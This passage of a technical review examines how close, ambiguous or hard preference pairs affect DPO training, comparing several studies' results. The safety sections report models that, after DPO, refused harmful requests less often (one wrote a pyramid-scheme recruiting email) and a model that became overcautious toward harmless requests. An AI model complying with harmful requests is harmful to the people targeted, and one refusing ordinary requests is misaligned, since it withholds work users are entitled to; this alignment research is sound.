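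On the small-gap subset, the training loss fell more slowly, the model ranked fewer pairs correctly, and the margins stayed narrow. These curves show slow learning rather than instability. Pang and colleagues suggest unstable gradients as a possible cause, but they plot neither gradient norms nor spikes. We would expect slow learning if many small-gap pairs have a $q$ near one half, because opposing labels then largely cancel. The runs were also short. With the batch size of 128 that Pang and colleagues use elsewhere, 5,000 pairs make only 39 steps, so a slow-learning model would still be undertrained at the end.

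They also tested training on 2,000 pairs whose responses had identical ratings. Llama 3 8B's raw win rate fell from 10.2% to 6.3% after training on pairs of two good responses and to 7.6% after training on pairs of two bad ones. Mistral 7B's rose from 1.2% to 2.4% and 1.9%, respectively. The standard errors are about one point for Llama and half a point for Mistral, so Llama's decline is probably real. But it was only three to four points, and Mistral did not get worse.

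### Supervised training on the closest pairs

Pang and colleagues conclude that close pairs need a different loss. Their method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the other pairs, from the widest gap to the narrowest. It then switches to supervised training on the chosen responses of the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5, about 12% of the dataset. These are their AlpacaEval 2 results for Llama 3 8B:

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
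|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| MixDPO, supervised training on gaps below 0.5 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| MixDPO, supervised training on gaps below 1 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| MixDPO, supervised training on gaps below 1.5 | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| MixDPO, with the closest tenth moved to DPO | 8.7% | 30.3% |
| Supervised training on all chosen responses | 0.3% | 1.7% |

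The most informative run moved the closest tenth of the pairs from supervised training to DPO and the next closest tenth from DPO to supervised training, so each method still got the same number of pairs. The swap lowered the length-controlled win rate by 5.7 points. The closest pairs therefore did more good, or less harm, under supervised training than under DPO.

The gain does not extend to pairs that are slightly less close. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 moves about 11,000 more pairs from DPO to supervised training, and the length-controlled win rate drops by more than half. Either these pairs are more useful under DPO, or a long supervised stage itself harms the model. The second explanation is plausible, because supervised training on all the chosen responses left the model worse than before.

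Length may explain part of the improvement. Pang and colleagues note that the supervised stage counteracts DPO's tendency to produce overly long answers, which could raise a length-controlled score even if the model learned nothing about quality from the close pairs. A control with supervised training on the same number of randomly chosen pairs would help settle this. The benefit also varies by benchmark. On Arena-Hard, MixDPO scored 16.6% with Llama, below DPO's 20.4%, and the two methods were level with Mistral.

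### Rating gaps and the quality of the chosen response

Subsets with different rating gaps also differ in how good their chosen responses are. On a scale of 1 to 10, a gap of 5 is possible only if the chosen response scores at least 6, whereas a gap of 0.5 can occur between two bad answers. The wide-gap subset may therefore have produced a better model because its chosen responses were better.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, separated the effect of the chosen response's quality from that of the gap in score between the chosen and rejected responses. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on versions of UltraFeedback, using a reward model to score the responses. When the gaps were similar, improving the chosen responses raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 7.1 to 8.7 points. They then kept the chosen responses identical and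 changed only the rejected ones. Widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the win rate by 1.4 points. In a second dataset, widening the gap from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the win rate by 0.8 points.

A further experiment gave a similar result. When the chosen response was always the best of five, the win rate was 33.6% if the rejected response was nearly as good and 36.5% if it was the worst. When the rejected response was always the worst, the win rate rose from 25.8% with a low-quality chosen response to 36.5% with the best one.

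Most of the difference between the rating-gap subsets could therefore come from the quality of the chosen responses. The same may be true of the high-variance prompts that Guo and colleagues favoured, because a wide spread of rewards among five responses often means that the best one is very good. But the small gaps in these experiments are not near-ties, since a gap of 1.3 corresponds to a preference probability of 0.79 in the Bradley-Terry model. Pan and colleagues show that moderately close pairs do little harm when the chosen responses are good, but their results don't show what happens when the preference probability is closer to 0.5.

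### Pairs that models learn late

Gao and colleagues define a pair's difficulty by how long a model takes to learn it. A pair's learned step is the point in training after which its margin stays above 0.4, which corresponds to a $p$ of 0.60. They measured this step for 300 held-out pairs, in ten runs for each of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models learned these pairs in much the same order, even though the runs used different training data and random seeds.

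Tracking every pair through training takes a lot of compute, so Gao and colleagues use validation loss to rank a full dataset. They split the data in half, train a model on each half, and compute the DPO loss of each pair under the model that was not trained on it. They repeat this for three random splits, training six models in total, and average the losses for each pair. Ranking pairs by average validation loss gives nearly the same order as ranking them by average learned step, with a correlation of about 0.93.

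Selective DPO discards the half of UltraFeedback with the highest validation loss and trains on the rest from easy to difficult. It did much better than DPO:

| Model | Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | DPO, all pairs | 15.1% | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Selective DPO | 27.1% | 28.9% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO, all pairs | 18.2% | 15.5% | 15.9% |
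| Llama 3 8B | Selective DPO | 24.9% | 25.3% | 24.1% |

Gao and colleagues report gains of 9 to 16 points in raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2, but smaller length-controlled gains of 12.0 and 6.7 points. They acknowledge that their method favours longer answers. They also took the DPO results from the SimPO paper, so differences in set-up may account for some of the improvement.

Their own side-by-side runs avoid that problem. They trained four models on two datasets with three random seeds each, and used the reward model ArmoRM as the judge. On UltraFeedback, including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by an average of 9.4 points. Shuffling the easy half gave about the same result as sorting it, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs rather than from the order.

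The best share of pairs to leave out depended on the model's size. On a smaller dataset of about 7,000 pairs from Argilla, the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64% of pairs, the 7-billion model on the easiest 71% and the 14-billion model on the easiest 81%. Gao and colleagues infer that the most difficult pairs exceed a small model's capacity. Larger models may also rank more of the pairs correctly, so the best cut-off could rise with the share of pairs a model can learn to rank.

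Discarding difficult pairs also hurt performance in mathematics, which many of those pairs involve. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, Mistral scored 30.4% after standard DPO but only 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of half raised the score to 28.6%. Part of the drop occurred because the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that was marked wrong. Llama's score fell by six points, and Gemma's by less than one.

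### Three tests of the cause

When Gao and colleagues trained on pairs ordered from easy to difficult, performance declined once training reached the difficult pairs. To find out why, they ran three tests on Mistral 7B with the Argilla dataset, each removing one possible cause to see whether the decline would disappear.

In a first test, reversing the labels of the 40% of pairs with the highest validation loss did not remove the decline. This makes it unlikely that most of those labels are wrong, but many still could be. If 30% were wrong, reversing every label would make 70% wrong.

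A more selective correction on UltraFeedback reversed only the labels that ArmoRM identified as mistaken. It raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama, so errors that ArmoRM can detect explain little of the harm on that dataset. However, some labels are clearly wrong. In one of the three Argilla pairs with the highest validation loss, the prompt is a request to punctuate a short travel caption. The rejected response only punctuates it, while the chosen one goes on to describe the scenery at length.

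Next, they mixed randomly sampled pairs into every batch, so the model trained on both easy and difficult pairs throughout. This did not help either, which counts against the idea that the model forgets what it learned from easy pairs when the data suddenly changes.

Finally, raising or lowering the learning rate neither removed nor delayed the decline. This is evidence against an explanation based on step size. If difficult pairs did harm because high curvature made the steps overshoot, a low enough learning rate would prevent the harm. A lower rate should also reduce harm from gradient noise, because the model averages over more batches before moving far.

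The result fits better with difficult pairs pushing the model, on average, in a direction that lowers its score. Changing the learning rate changes the size of those steps but not their direction. This argument has limits, because at a small enough learning rate the model would barely change and its score could not decline. The test also covers only one model and one dataset. The pairs with the highest validation loss are confident errors, where the curvature in the margin is low, so the test provides less evidence about pairs with $p$ near one half.

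### Training on the tenth with the smallest implicit reward gap

Qi and colleagues recommend almost the opposite selection. They compute each pair's implicit reward gap, which is its DPO margin, under a Llama 3 model already trained on preference data. They keep the tenth of the dataset with the smallest gaps and use it to train two other models, Gemma 2 2B as a reward model and Tulu 3 8B with DPO.

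The table compares this tenth with a random tenth and the full dataset. RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better response higher. AlpacaEval 2 results are length-controlled win rates. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | RewardBench: smallest gaps | Random tenth | All pairs | AlpacaEval 2: smallest gaps | Random tenth | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
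| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Models trained on the smallest-gap tenth of pairs beat those trained on a random tenth on every dataset in both tasks. For DPO, the advantage was 0.9 to 1.3 points, about the usual standard error on AlpacaEval 2, but its consistency suggests a small real benefit. At the very least, the close pairs did not make models worse than the same number of random pairs did.

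The comparison with the full dataset is less clear. With DPO, training on the selected tenth gave better results than training on all the data on seven of eight measures (raw and length-controlled win rates for each of four datasets). But on three of the four datasets, training on a random tenth also gave a higher raw win rate than training on all the data, so some of this advantage came from training on less data.

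Reward models trained on the full data scored higher overall than those trained on Qi and colleagues' subset for Skywork, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow. The same was true for Anthropic's human-labelled helpfulness and harmlessness data, where the full data scored 71.1% and the subset 70.5%. Qi and colleagues write that their subset beats the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases, but in their reward-model table it does so in 11 of 20 (55%).

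Reasoning was the main weakness. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the reward model trained on the selected tenth of Skywork scored 61.4%, compared with 63.4% for one trained on a random tenth and 83.5% for one trained on the full data. Training on the selected tenth of SHP or RLHFlow also led to lower reasoning scores than training on a random tenth.

The selected pairs may not be close to the decision boundary, because ranking by the signed gap puts the scoring model's worst errors first. If that model ranks more than a tenth of the pairs opposite to their labels, every selected pair has a negative margin. This could easily have happened, because annotators often disagree with each other about preference data.

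Results for different subset sizes suggest that the pairs with the very lowest gaps are poor training data. On SHP, Qi and colleagues found that training on the lowest 5% gave a RewardBench score of 62.8%, against 70.6% for the lowest 10% and 71.1% for the lowest 15%. Too little data probably doesn't explain the difference, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, while their UltraFeedback subset scored 73.3% with only about 6,000. The datasets differ in other ways, and there was no random 5% for comparison. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if the lowest-gap pairs contain many wrong labels and the less extreme ones are more useful.

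Length does not account for the whole benefit. The selected Skywork responses were about 7% longer than average, but choosing the longest tenth of pairs gave a RewardBench score of 73.0%, compared with 75.9% for choosing the pairs with the smallest gaps.

### Weak-margin pairs in mathematics

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) also uses close pairs, to train models in mathematical reasoning. A language-model judge scores solutions from 0 to 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence. The first training phase uses 3,150 pairs from 450 problems to teach a model which solution strategy to choose. The second uses 2,680 pairs to teach it to carry out a strategy well, and prioritises weak-margin pairs, whose scores differ by less than 0.15.

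Mohsin and colleagues assume that $q$ follows from these scores through the Bradley-Terry model, in which case a gap of 0.15 would give a $q$ of only 0.54. But they always label the higher-scoring solution as chosen, so the labels are much more consistent than this $q$ implies.

The second phase improved all seven models that Mohsin and colleagues trained. DeepSeek-R1 8B averaged 48.3% on three mathematics benchmarks before training, 49.2% after the first phase and 54.2% after the second. Weak-margin pairs evidently did not ruin the training. The ablations test the two phases separately but not pairs with different margins, so it is unclear how much the weak-margin pairs contributed. Their share of the data is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 25% in the description of the method and 42.9% in the dataset statistics.

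The second phase also introduces corrected solutions, which alone could explain the improvement. About three quarters of its pairs consist of two original solutions to the same problem. Each problem has only one original solution per strategy, so these pairs must compare different strategies, although Mohsin and colleagues describe the phase's pairs as sharing a strategy. The gain could therefore come partly from further training in choosing a strategy.

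### Why the results disagree

These experiments differ in what they call close or difficult:

| Study | Pairs in question | Model trained | Data used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | Small gap between language-model ratings | Llama 3 8B | 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs per subset | Worse than pairs with wide gaps |
| Pan and colleagues | Smaller gap in reward-model scores, same chosen responses | Tulu 3 8B | Versions of UltraFeedback | 0.8 to 1.4 points worse |
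| Gao and colleagues | High loss under held-out models | Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | Easiest half of UltraFeedback against all of it | Including them costs 9.4 points on average |
| Qi and colleagues | Lowest signed margin under another model | Tulu 3 8B (DPO) | A tenth of each of four datasets | 0.9 to 1.3 points better than random pairs |
| Mohsin and colleagues | Judge's scores differ by less than 0.15 | Seven models | 2,680 second-phase pairs, 25% or 43% of them weak | Models improve, but no test without these pairs |

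The sharpest conflict is between Gao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues. Selecting pairs by high loss is the same as selecting them by low signed margin, so one group discards the kind of pair that the other keeps. Neither study isolates pairs near the decision boundary. Suppose the held-out models rank 70% of pairs correctly. Selective DPO, which discards half the pairs, would then remove the 30% they rank wrongly and the 20% they rank correctly by the narrowest margins, and either set could be causing the harm.

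The choice of ranking model may also matter. The held-out models in Selective DPO start from the same weights as the model in training and learn from the same dataset, so a high loss marks a pair that is hard for that model to learn. Qi and colleagues use a separate model that has already had extensive preference training, and a pair that it ranks wrongly may still be easy for Tulu 3 to learn. Gao and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model benefited somewhat less from a ranking by 3-billion-parameter models than from one by models of its own size.

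The amount of data could change the outcome too. Qi and colleagues found that Selective DPO, one of their baselines, did no better than random selection in DPO. But they limited every method to a tenth of the data, while Gao and colleagues keep half and warn that keeping too little leaves only the simplest pairs. The best choice may shift from difficult pairs to easy ones as the number of pairs kept grows. Qi and colleagues may also have tested a different method, because they describe Selective DPO as favouring pairs with large margins and low reward-model uncertainty, whereas it selects pairs by validation loss.

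The choice of judge also affects the results. The DPO version of Llama 3 8B released with the SimPO paper has a length-controlled win rate of 18.2% in Gao and colleagues' table, but Pang and colleagues got 9.4% when they re-evaluated it with GPT-4.1 as the judge. With the same judge, Selective DPO had a higher raw win rate than DPO (30.4% against 16.8%) but a slightly lower length-controlled win rate (8.9%), so discarding the difficult half of the pairs gave no benefit once length was controlled for.

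Tasks with checkable answers may also differ from open-ended chat. Wu and colleagues improved mathematics scores with SAGE, although its filter often keeps pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Such pairs usually still have correct labels in their data, but when a model confidently disagrees with a label in chat data, that label is more likely to be mistaken or a matter of taste.

One experiment could separate these explanations. It would use a common set of easy pairs and split the difficult pairs into those with a validation loss near 0.69, where the held-out models favour neither response, and those with a much higher loss, where they strongly favour the rejected one. Several annotators would judge each difficult pair to estimate $q$. Four models would then train on the easy set plus one addition each: pairs near 0.69 with a high $q$, high-loss pairs with a high $q$, pairs near 0.69 with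 a $q$ near one half, or, as a control, more easy pairs. The additions should match in number of pairs, length and quality of the chosen responses.

If the model's indecision about a pair is enough to cause harm, training on undecided pairs with a high $q$ should produce a worse model than the control. If the harm comes from pairs the model cannot learn, the confident errors should cause it. If only the undecided pairs with $q$ near one half do harm, the problem is disagreement among annotators, and a filter based on $p$ would discard useful pairs along with the ambiguous ones.

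## If close pairs do harm, what causes it?

Close pairs could do harm for several reasons. The curvature of the loss near the model's boundary could disturb the updates. The labels could be wrong, or arbitrary because people disagree. The two responses could be so similar that training the model to make one less likely also makes the other less likely. Or the pairs could be too hard for the model to learn. A filter that removes "difficult" pairs may remove all of these problems at once, so if the model improves, we can't tell which one caused the harm.

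### Pairs that separate the explanations

Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 23, and the two responses are the same worked solution except that one gives 391 and the other 381. The texts differ by a single digit, but 391 is right, so $q$ is close to 1 if the label is correct. The necklace pair is the reverse case, with two very different answers and evenly split annotators. Similar wording and divided opinion are therefore separate properties, and the explanations based on them make different predictions:

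| Pair | Wording | $q$ | Harm expected from arbitrary labels? | Harm expected from similar responses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 391 against 381 | Nearly identical | Near 1 | No | Yes |
| Long against short necklace answer | Very different | Near one half | Yes | No |
| Two refusals of the same harmful request | Similar | Near one half | Yes | Yes |
| A refusal against a harmful answer | Very different | Near 1 | No | No |

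At the start of standard DPO, $p$ is one half in all four rows, so the curvature in the margin is the same for each. If that curvature caused the harm, all four kinds of pair should be equally harmful at first. The curvature in the parameters also grows with $\lVert\nabla m\rVert^2$, which is usually small for near-identical responses, so if this curvature were the cause, the similar pairs should be the safest. If limited capacity were the cause, the harm should depend on the model. A small model that can't multiply might never learn the first pair, while a larger one would learn it easily.

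### Labels that go against the majority

If 55% of people prefer one response, a single annotator will choose the other 45% of the time. Taking the majority vote of three annotators only lowers this to 43%. If 90% of people prefer one response, the majority of three will choose the other less than 3% of the time.

Annotators often disagree. As described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that put preference noise at 20% to 40% for both human and language-model annotators. That range covers both incorrect and ambiguous preferences, which have different effects. A wrong label on a clear pair always pushes the model in the wrong direction. When annotators are evenly split and the model is undecided, opposing labels cancel on average. They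 waste training steps and add noise, but they push the model in a consistent direction only if the annotators share a bias, such as a liking for long answers.

DPO makes wrong labels more influential as the model improves, because it weights each pair by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the labelled preference. Suppose the model gives the better response a 0.9 probability of being preferred in two pairs, one labelled correctly and the other backwards. The correct label gets a weight of 0.1 and the wrong one gets 0.9, as much as nine correct labels combined. On the boundary, both would have a weight of 0.5.

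*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overfitted model may rank an ambiguous pair against its label more strongly than the reference model did, and that DPO then makes a large update. If that is right, ambiguous pairs do the most harm after they have moved to the wrong side of the model's boundary, not while they are on it.

### Why the loss is a poor detector of wrong labels

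A wrong label should eventually produce a high loss, so it seems natural to find wrong labels by looking for high losses. Liang and colleagues prove a theorem about why this is difficult with DPO. They assume that each label has been flipped with the same probability $\eta$, which is below one half. Let $P$ be the probability that people prefer the better response. A model that minimises the expected DPO loss on the flipped data gives that response a probability of

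$$P' = \tfrac12 + (1-2\eta)\left(P-\tfrac12\right).$$

Flipping therefore pulls the model's answer towards one half. With $P = 0.6$ and 30% of labels flipped, $P'$ is 0.54.

Now take two such pairs, one with the correct label and one with a flipped label. The ideal model gives the correct label a probability of 0.54 and the flipped one 0.46, so the flipped label has the higher loss. But a model that has not finished training will be off by some amount. If it can be off by up to $\delta$ on each pair, the order of the losses is certain only when $\delta$ is less than half the gap, or 0.04. For pairs with preference probabilities $P_1$ and $P_2$, the condition is

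$$\delta < \frac{1-2\eta}{2}\,(P_1+P_2-1).$$

When $P = 0.9$ for both pairs, the model can be off by 0.16. Wrong labels are therefore hardest to find among pairs that people disagree about.

The theorem gives a worst-case guarantee, so high loss can still be a useful sign of a wrong label on average. Liang and colleagues tested this by flipping labels in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, and training Llama 2 7B. About 34% of the fifth of pairs with the highest DPO loss had flipped labels, so discarding that fifth would have removed about two unflipped pairs for every flipped one. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that reversing the labels of high-loss pairs did not stop the decline in performance.

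The theorem also treats the majority's choice as the correct label. If a dataset stores one person's vote per pair, 40% of votes at $P = 0.6$ already go against the majority. Flipping 30% of all votes at random raises this to 46%.

### A noise-tolerant loss that favours undecided pairs

ROPO replaces the DPO loss with one that gives less weight to pairs the model confidently ranks against their labels. It adds a second term, equal to $1-p$, whose slope with respect to the margin has size $p(1-p)$. That is exactly the curvature of the DPO loss. The combined weight on a pair is

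$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\big[(1-p)+\alpha\,p(1-p)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second term and is 14 in the main experiments. The factor in front scales the highest weight to 1.

| Margin | $p$ | DPO weight | ROPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

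Liang and colleagues' loss gives the most weight to pairs whose two responses the model rates almost equally, with the peak at $p = 0.46$, close to the boundary. They describe the loss as suppressing samples "with high uncertainty", but by this they mean pairs whose labels contradict the model's predictions.

The second term tolerates noise because it gives opposing labels equal weight at every $p$, so training still favours the majority side as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. Under DPO, the minority's labels gain weight as the model moves towards the majority, until the two sides balance at $p = q$. The second term's disadvantage is that it pushes a 55% preference towards certainty, just as it does a 95% one.

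ROPO alternates between training and filtering. After each round of training, it discards the pairs with the highest loss, 20% of the dataset in the main experiments. It then samples new responses to the discarded prompts, pairs each with the two original responses, and treats the new response as the rejected one. Of these candidates, it keeps the pair with the lowest loss. The table gives win rates for Mistral 7B with GPT-4 as the judge:

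| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback: DPO | UltraFeedback: ROPO | TL;DR: DPO | TL;DR: ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6% | 91.1% | 63.0% | 79.0% |
| 20% | 86.2% | 88.6% | 56.8% | 77.8% |
| 40% | 82.7% | 87.7% | 49.6% | 75.8% |

Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part of their method, but in their UltraFeedback ablation with 40% of labels flipped, changing the loss helped more. It raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, and adding filtering raised it to 88.1%. Without flipped labels, the new loss alone had a win rate of 89.2%, slightly below DPO. If heavy weights on undecided pairs destabilised training, we would expect a larger drop in quality than this, and no improvement on noisy data.

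These experiments show that wrong labels do harm, but they provide little evidence about pairs on which people are naturally divided. Flipping 40% of labels moves the ideal model's probability by 0.4 on a unanimous pair and by only 0.04 on a pair with 55% agreement. Nearly all the damage from random flips must therefore come from clear pairs with wrong labels.

### How one response drags the other down

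Even when every label is right, training on similar responses can lower the probability of the chosen one. A small DPO step moves the parameters along $a-b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. This changes the chosen log-probability in proportion to $a\cdot(a-b)$, so by the formula for gradient entanglement given earlier, the chosen response loses probability when $a\cdot b > \lVert a\rVert^2$. Equivalently, the cosine between the two gradients must exceed $\lVert a\rVert/\lVert b\rVert$. This requires the rejected response to have the longer gradient, as it usually did in the measurements reported in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*.

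For example, let the two gradients have lengths 10 and 12. At a cosine of 0.8, $a\cdot b$ is 96, so the chosen response gains 4 units and the rejected one loses 48. At a cosine of 0.9, $a\cdot b$ is 108. The chosen response now loses 8 units, but the rejected one loses 36, so the margin still grows by 28.

The same paper traces the overlap to shared words, using a simplified model in which training adjusts the next-word probabilities directly. When two responses differ in a single word in the middle, training leaves the probabilities of the words before it unchanged and raises the probability of the chosen version of that word. Each later word in the chosen response becomes less likely, provided it was initially more likely there than in the rejected response. The total fall is therefore larger when the shared ending is longer.

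An experiment with GPT-2 small supports this. The model had to label short messages as positive or negative, so the correct answer was clear. When the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen one gained probability. It lost probability when both words were followed by "sentiment", and lost more when they were followed by "sentiment based on my judgement". Disagreement among annotators can't explain this, since only the shared ending changed. However, the gradients never met the condition above in the two cases where the chosen response lost probability. The paper suggests the small-step approximation may be too loose. The formula explains how the responses are coupled, but it doesn't reliably predict when the chosen one will lose probability.

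The multiplication example allows a similar test. The simplified model predicts that the correct solution will gain probability if the answer comes at the end and lose probability if a long shared explanation follows the answer, even though $q$ and the number of differing digits are the same in both cases.

### From "No" to "Yes"

A fall in the chosen response's probability is harmless if the lost probability moves to other good responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this benign likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call the displacement catastrophic when the probability moves to responses with a very different or opposite meaning.

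Razin and colleagues first trained three models, each on a single prompt, to prefer one single-word answer over another. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell at some point from 0.85 to 0.01. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average. They kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step, so unstable optimisation did not cause the displacement.

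The shift towards "Yes" was brief. By step 25, almost all the probability had moved to "no" with a space in front, which has the right meaning. In Gemma-2B, "No" itself ended far more probable than it started. Each reported fall is the largest between any two steps of a run, not the change from start to finish.

Razin and colleagues explain the shift through the vectors a model uses to represent words. Training on this pair raises other words in proportion to how well their vectors align with the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Suppose, for illustration, that the first coordinate stands for meaning and the second for some unrelated property, with "No" at (−1, 0.5), "Never" at (−1.2, −0.5) and "Yes" at (1, 0.5). The difference is (0.2, 1), because subtracting the vectors cancels most of the meaning that "No" and "Never" share. Its inner product with "Yes" is 0.7 and with "No"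 only 0.3, so "Yes" gains more.

For longer responses, they derive a similarity score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). A hidden embedding is the vector a model computes at each position before predicting the next token. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = h_w\cdot h_l - \lVert h_w\rVert^2.$$

This score has the same form as the condition for gradients, with embeddings in place of $a$ and $b$, and computing it takes only one pass through the data. Razin and colleagues trained models on 512-pair subsets that differed in score. The higher the score, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring subsets it rose. Edit distance, which counts how much text must change to turn one response into the other, did not predict the falls.

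But CHES also depends on response length. Hidden embeddings tend to point in broadly the same direction, so the score is usually high when the rejected response is longer. If every word of the necklace answers had the same embedding of length 1, the score would be about −108,000 with the 356-word answer chosen and +16,000 with the 53-word answer chosen, even though the two responses are equally similar in both cases. So we can't tell from the subset experiment how much of the displacement comes from similarity and how much from length.

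### The fall in refusals

The most direct evidence on safety comes from an experiment in which Razin and colleagues trained models with DPO to refuse harmful requests more often. They took 435 prompts from the benchmark SORRY-Bench and had each model write two responses to each prompt. They always labelled a refusal as preferred over a harmful answer, and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same type. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals.

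Training lowered refusal rates when it was meant to raise them. On the training prompts, refusals fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and they fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. In one example, Llama twice politely refused to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme before training, but wrote the email afterward.

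Razin and colleagues then tried three remedies. They added a supervised term that rewards the chosen response directly, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, or they used "gold" pairs in which human raters had identified one refusal and one harmful answer. The table gives the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability:

| Training | Gemma | Llama | Refusals |
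|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO, lowest 5% by CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | Higher than with the supervised term |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering prevented the fall in refusals, although the chosen refusals still became much less likely. Safety depends on which responses gain probability. Some displacement is also unavoidable when the responses come from the model being trained. Any change to the model lowers the average log-probability of fresh samples from the original model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original model and the new one.

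The curvature in the margin can't explain the contrast between these runs, because every pair started with $p$ at one half, including the filtered and gold pairs that did no damage. But the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of similar responses from that of arbitrary labels. Few people would have a strong preference between two polite refusals, so most of the harmful pairs were both similar and close to $q$ = one half. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke the ties at random, which made those labels arbitrary. To separate the two causes, an experiment could use similar pairs with clear preferences, such as a sound refusal and a nearly identical one that gives away dangerous information.

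Other differences between the runs matter. The filtered set contained only about 18 pairs and was not compared with 18 random ones. At a batch size of 32, one pass over it takes a single step, compared with about twelve for the full set. The learning rate was $5\times10^{-6}$, ten times the rate Guo and colleagues used, while the gold runs used $10^{-6}$. Razin and colleagues counted a rate as stable if the loss ended lower than it began, so they did not rule out temporary instability here, although they did in the one-word experiment.

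### Later evidence on displacement

Other groups have confirmed that displacement is common, but not that it is usually harmful. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracks ten chosen responses while a small Qwen2 model trains on UltraFeedback for four epochs, and all ten steadily lost probability under DPO. An alternative loss, SquaredPO, reduced the displacement, but its benchmark results were mostly level with DPO's, slightly better in coding and worse in science and mathematics. Pang and colleagues suspect that displacement causes the harm from small-margin pairs, and give this as a reason for switching those pairs to supervised training. The switch helped, but it could have helped for other reasons, such as curbing overly long answers.

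DPO on safety data can also make models safer. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), it raised the share of safe responses from 86.0% to 94.2% on prompts from WildChat, a collection of user conversations. But the model also became overcautious, and the share of harmless requests it handled without refusing fell from 91.8% to 80.7%. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), DPO was applied to a small Portuguese model that complied with harmful requests. It separated the training pairs almost perfectly, but the model still refused none of 16 held-out requests. A wide margin means only that the relative odds of the two responses have shifted, so compliance can remain by far the most likely response.

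Razin and colleagues recommend pairs with more distinct responses, but it seems that responses can be too distinct. *More is Less* (2025) measures how easily a simple classifier can tell chosen responses from rejected ones. Models resisted harmful requests best when this was moderately easy. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones, the model appeared to learn superficial differences in style instead of safety.

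Researchers also disagree about how much similarity contributes to displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) attributes displacement to responses with similar meanings. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes it to the loss, which can fall when the rejected response becomes less likely, even if the chosen one does too. This explains why DPO allows displacement, but not why chosen responses become more likely in some subsets and less likely in others.

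*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) offers another explanation, based on response quality. In its analysis, DPO raises a response's probability if the response's true chance of winning comparisons is higher than the model implies. The better of two poor responses might therefore become less probable because it would lose to most other responses, even if the two have nothing in common.

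Changing the loss can weaken the coupling. If the loss pushes the chosen response's probability up with weight $d_w$ and the rejected one's down with weight $d_l$, the chosen response's probability falls when $a\cdot b > (d_w/d_l)\lVert a\rVert^2$. In DPO the two weights are always equal. The losses studied in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) set each weight from one response alone, so the push on a rejected response can fade once that response has become unlikely. A supervised term raises $d_w$ directly. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the decline in the chosen responses' probability was largely suppressed in training with such a term, but it did not test the same loss without the term.

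### Pairs the model cannot learn

Gao and colleagues favour limited capacity as the explanation, because larger models did best with a larger share of the difficult pairs. Limited capacity alone doesn't explain why a pair the model can't learn would do harm instead of having no effect.

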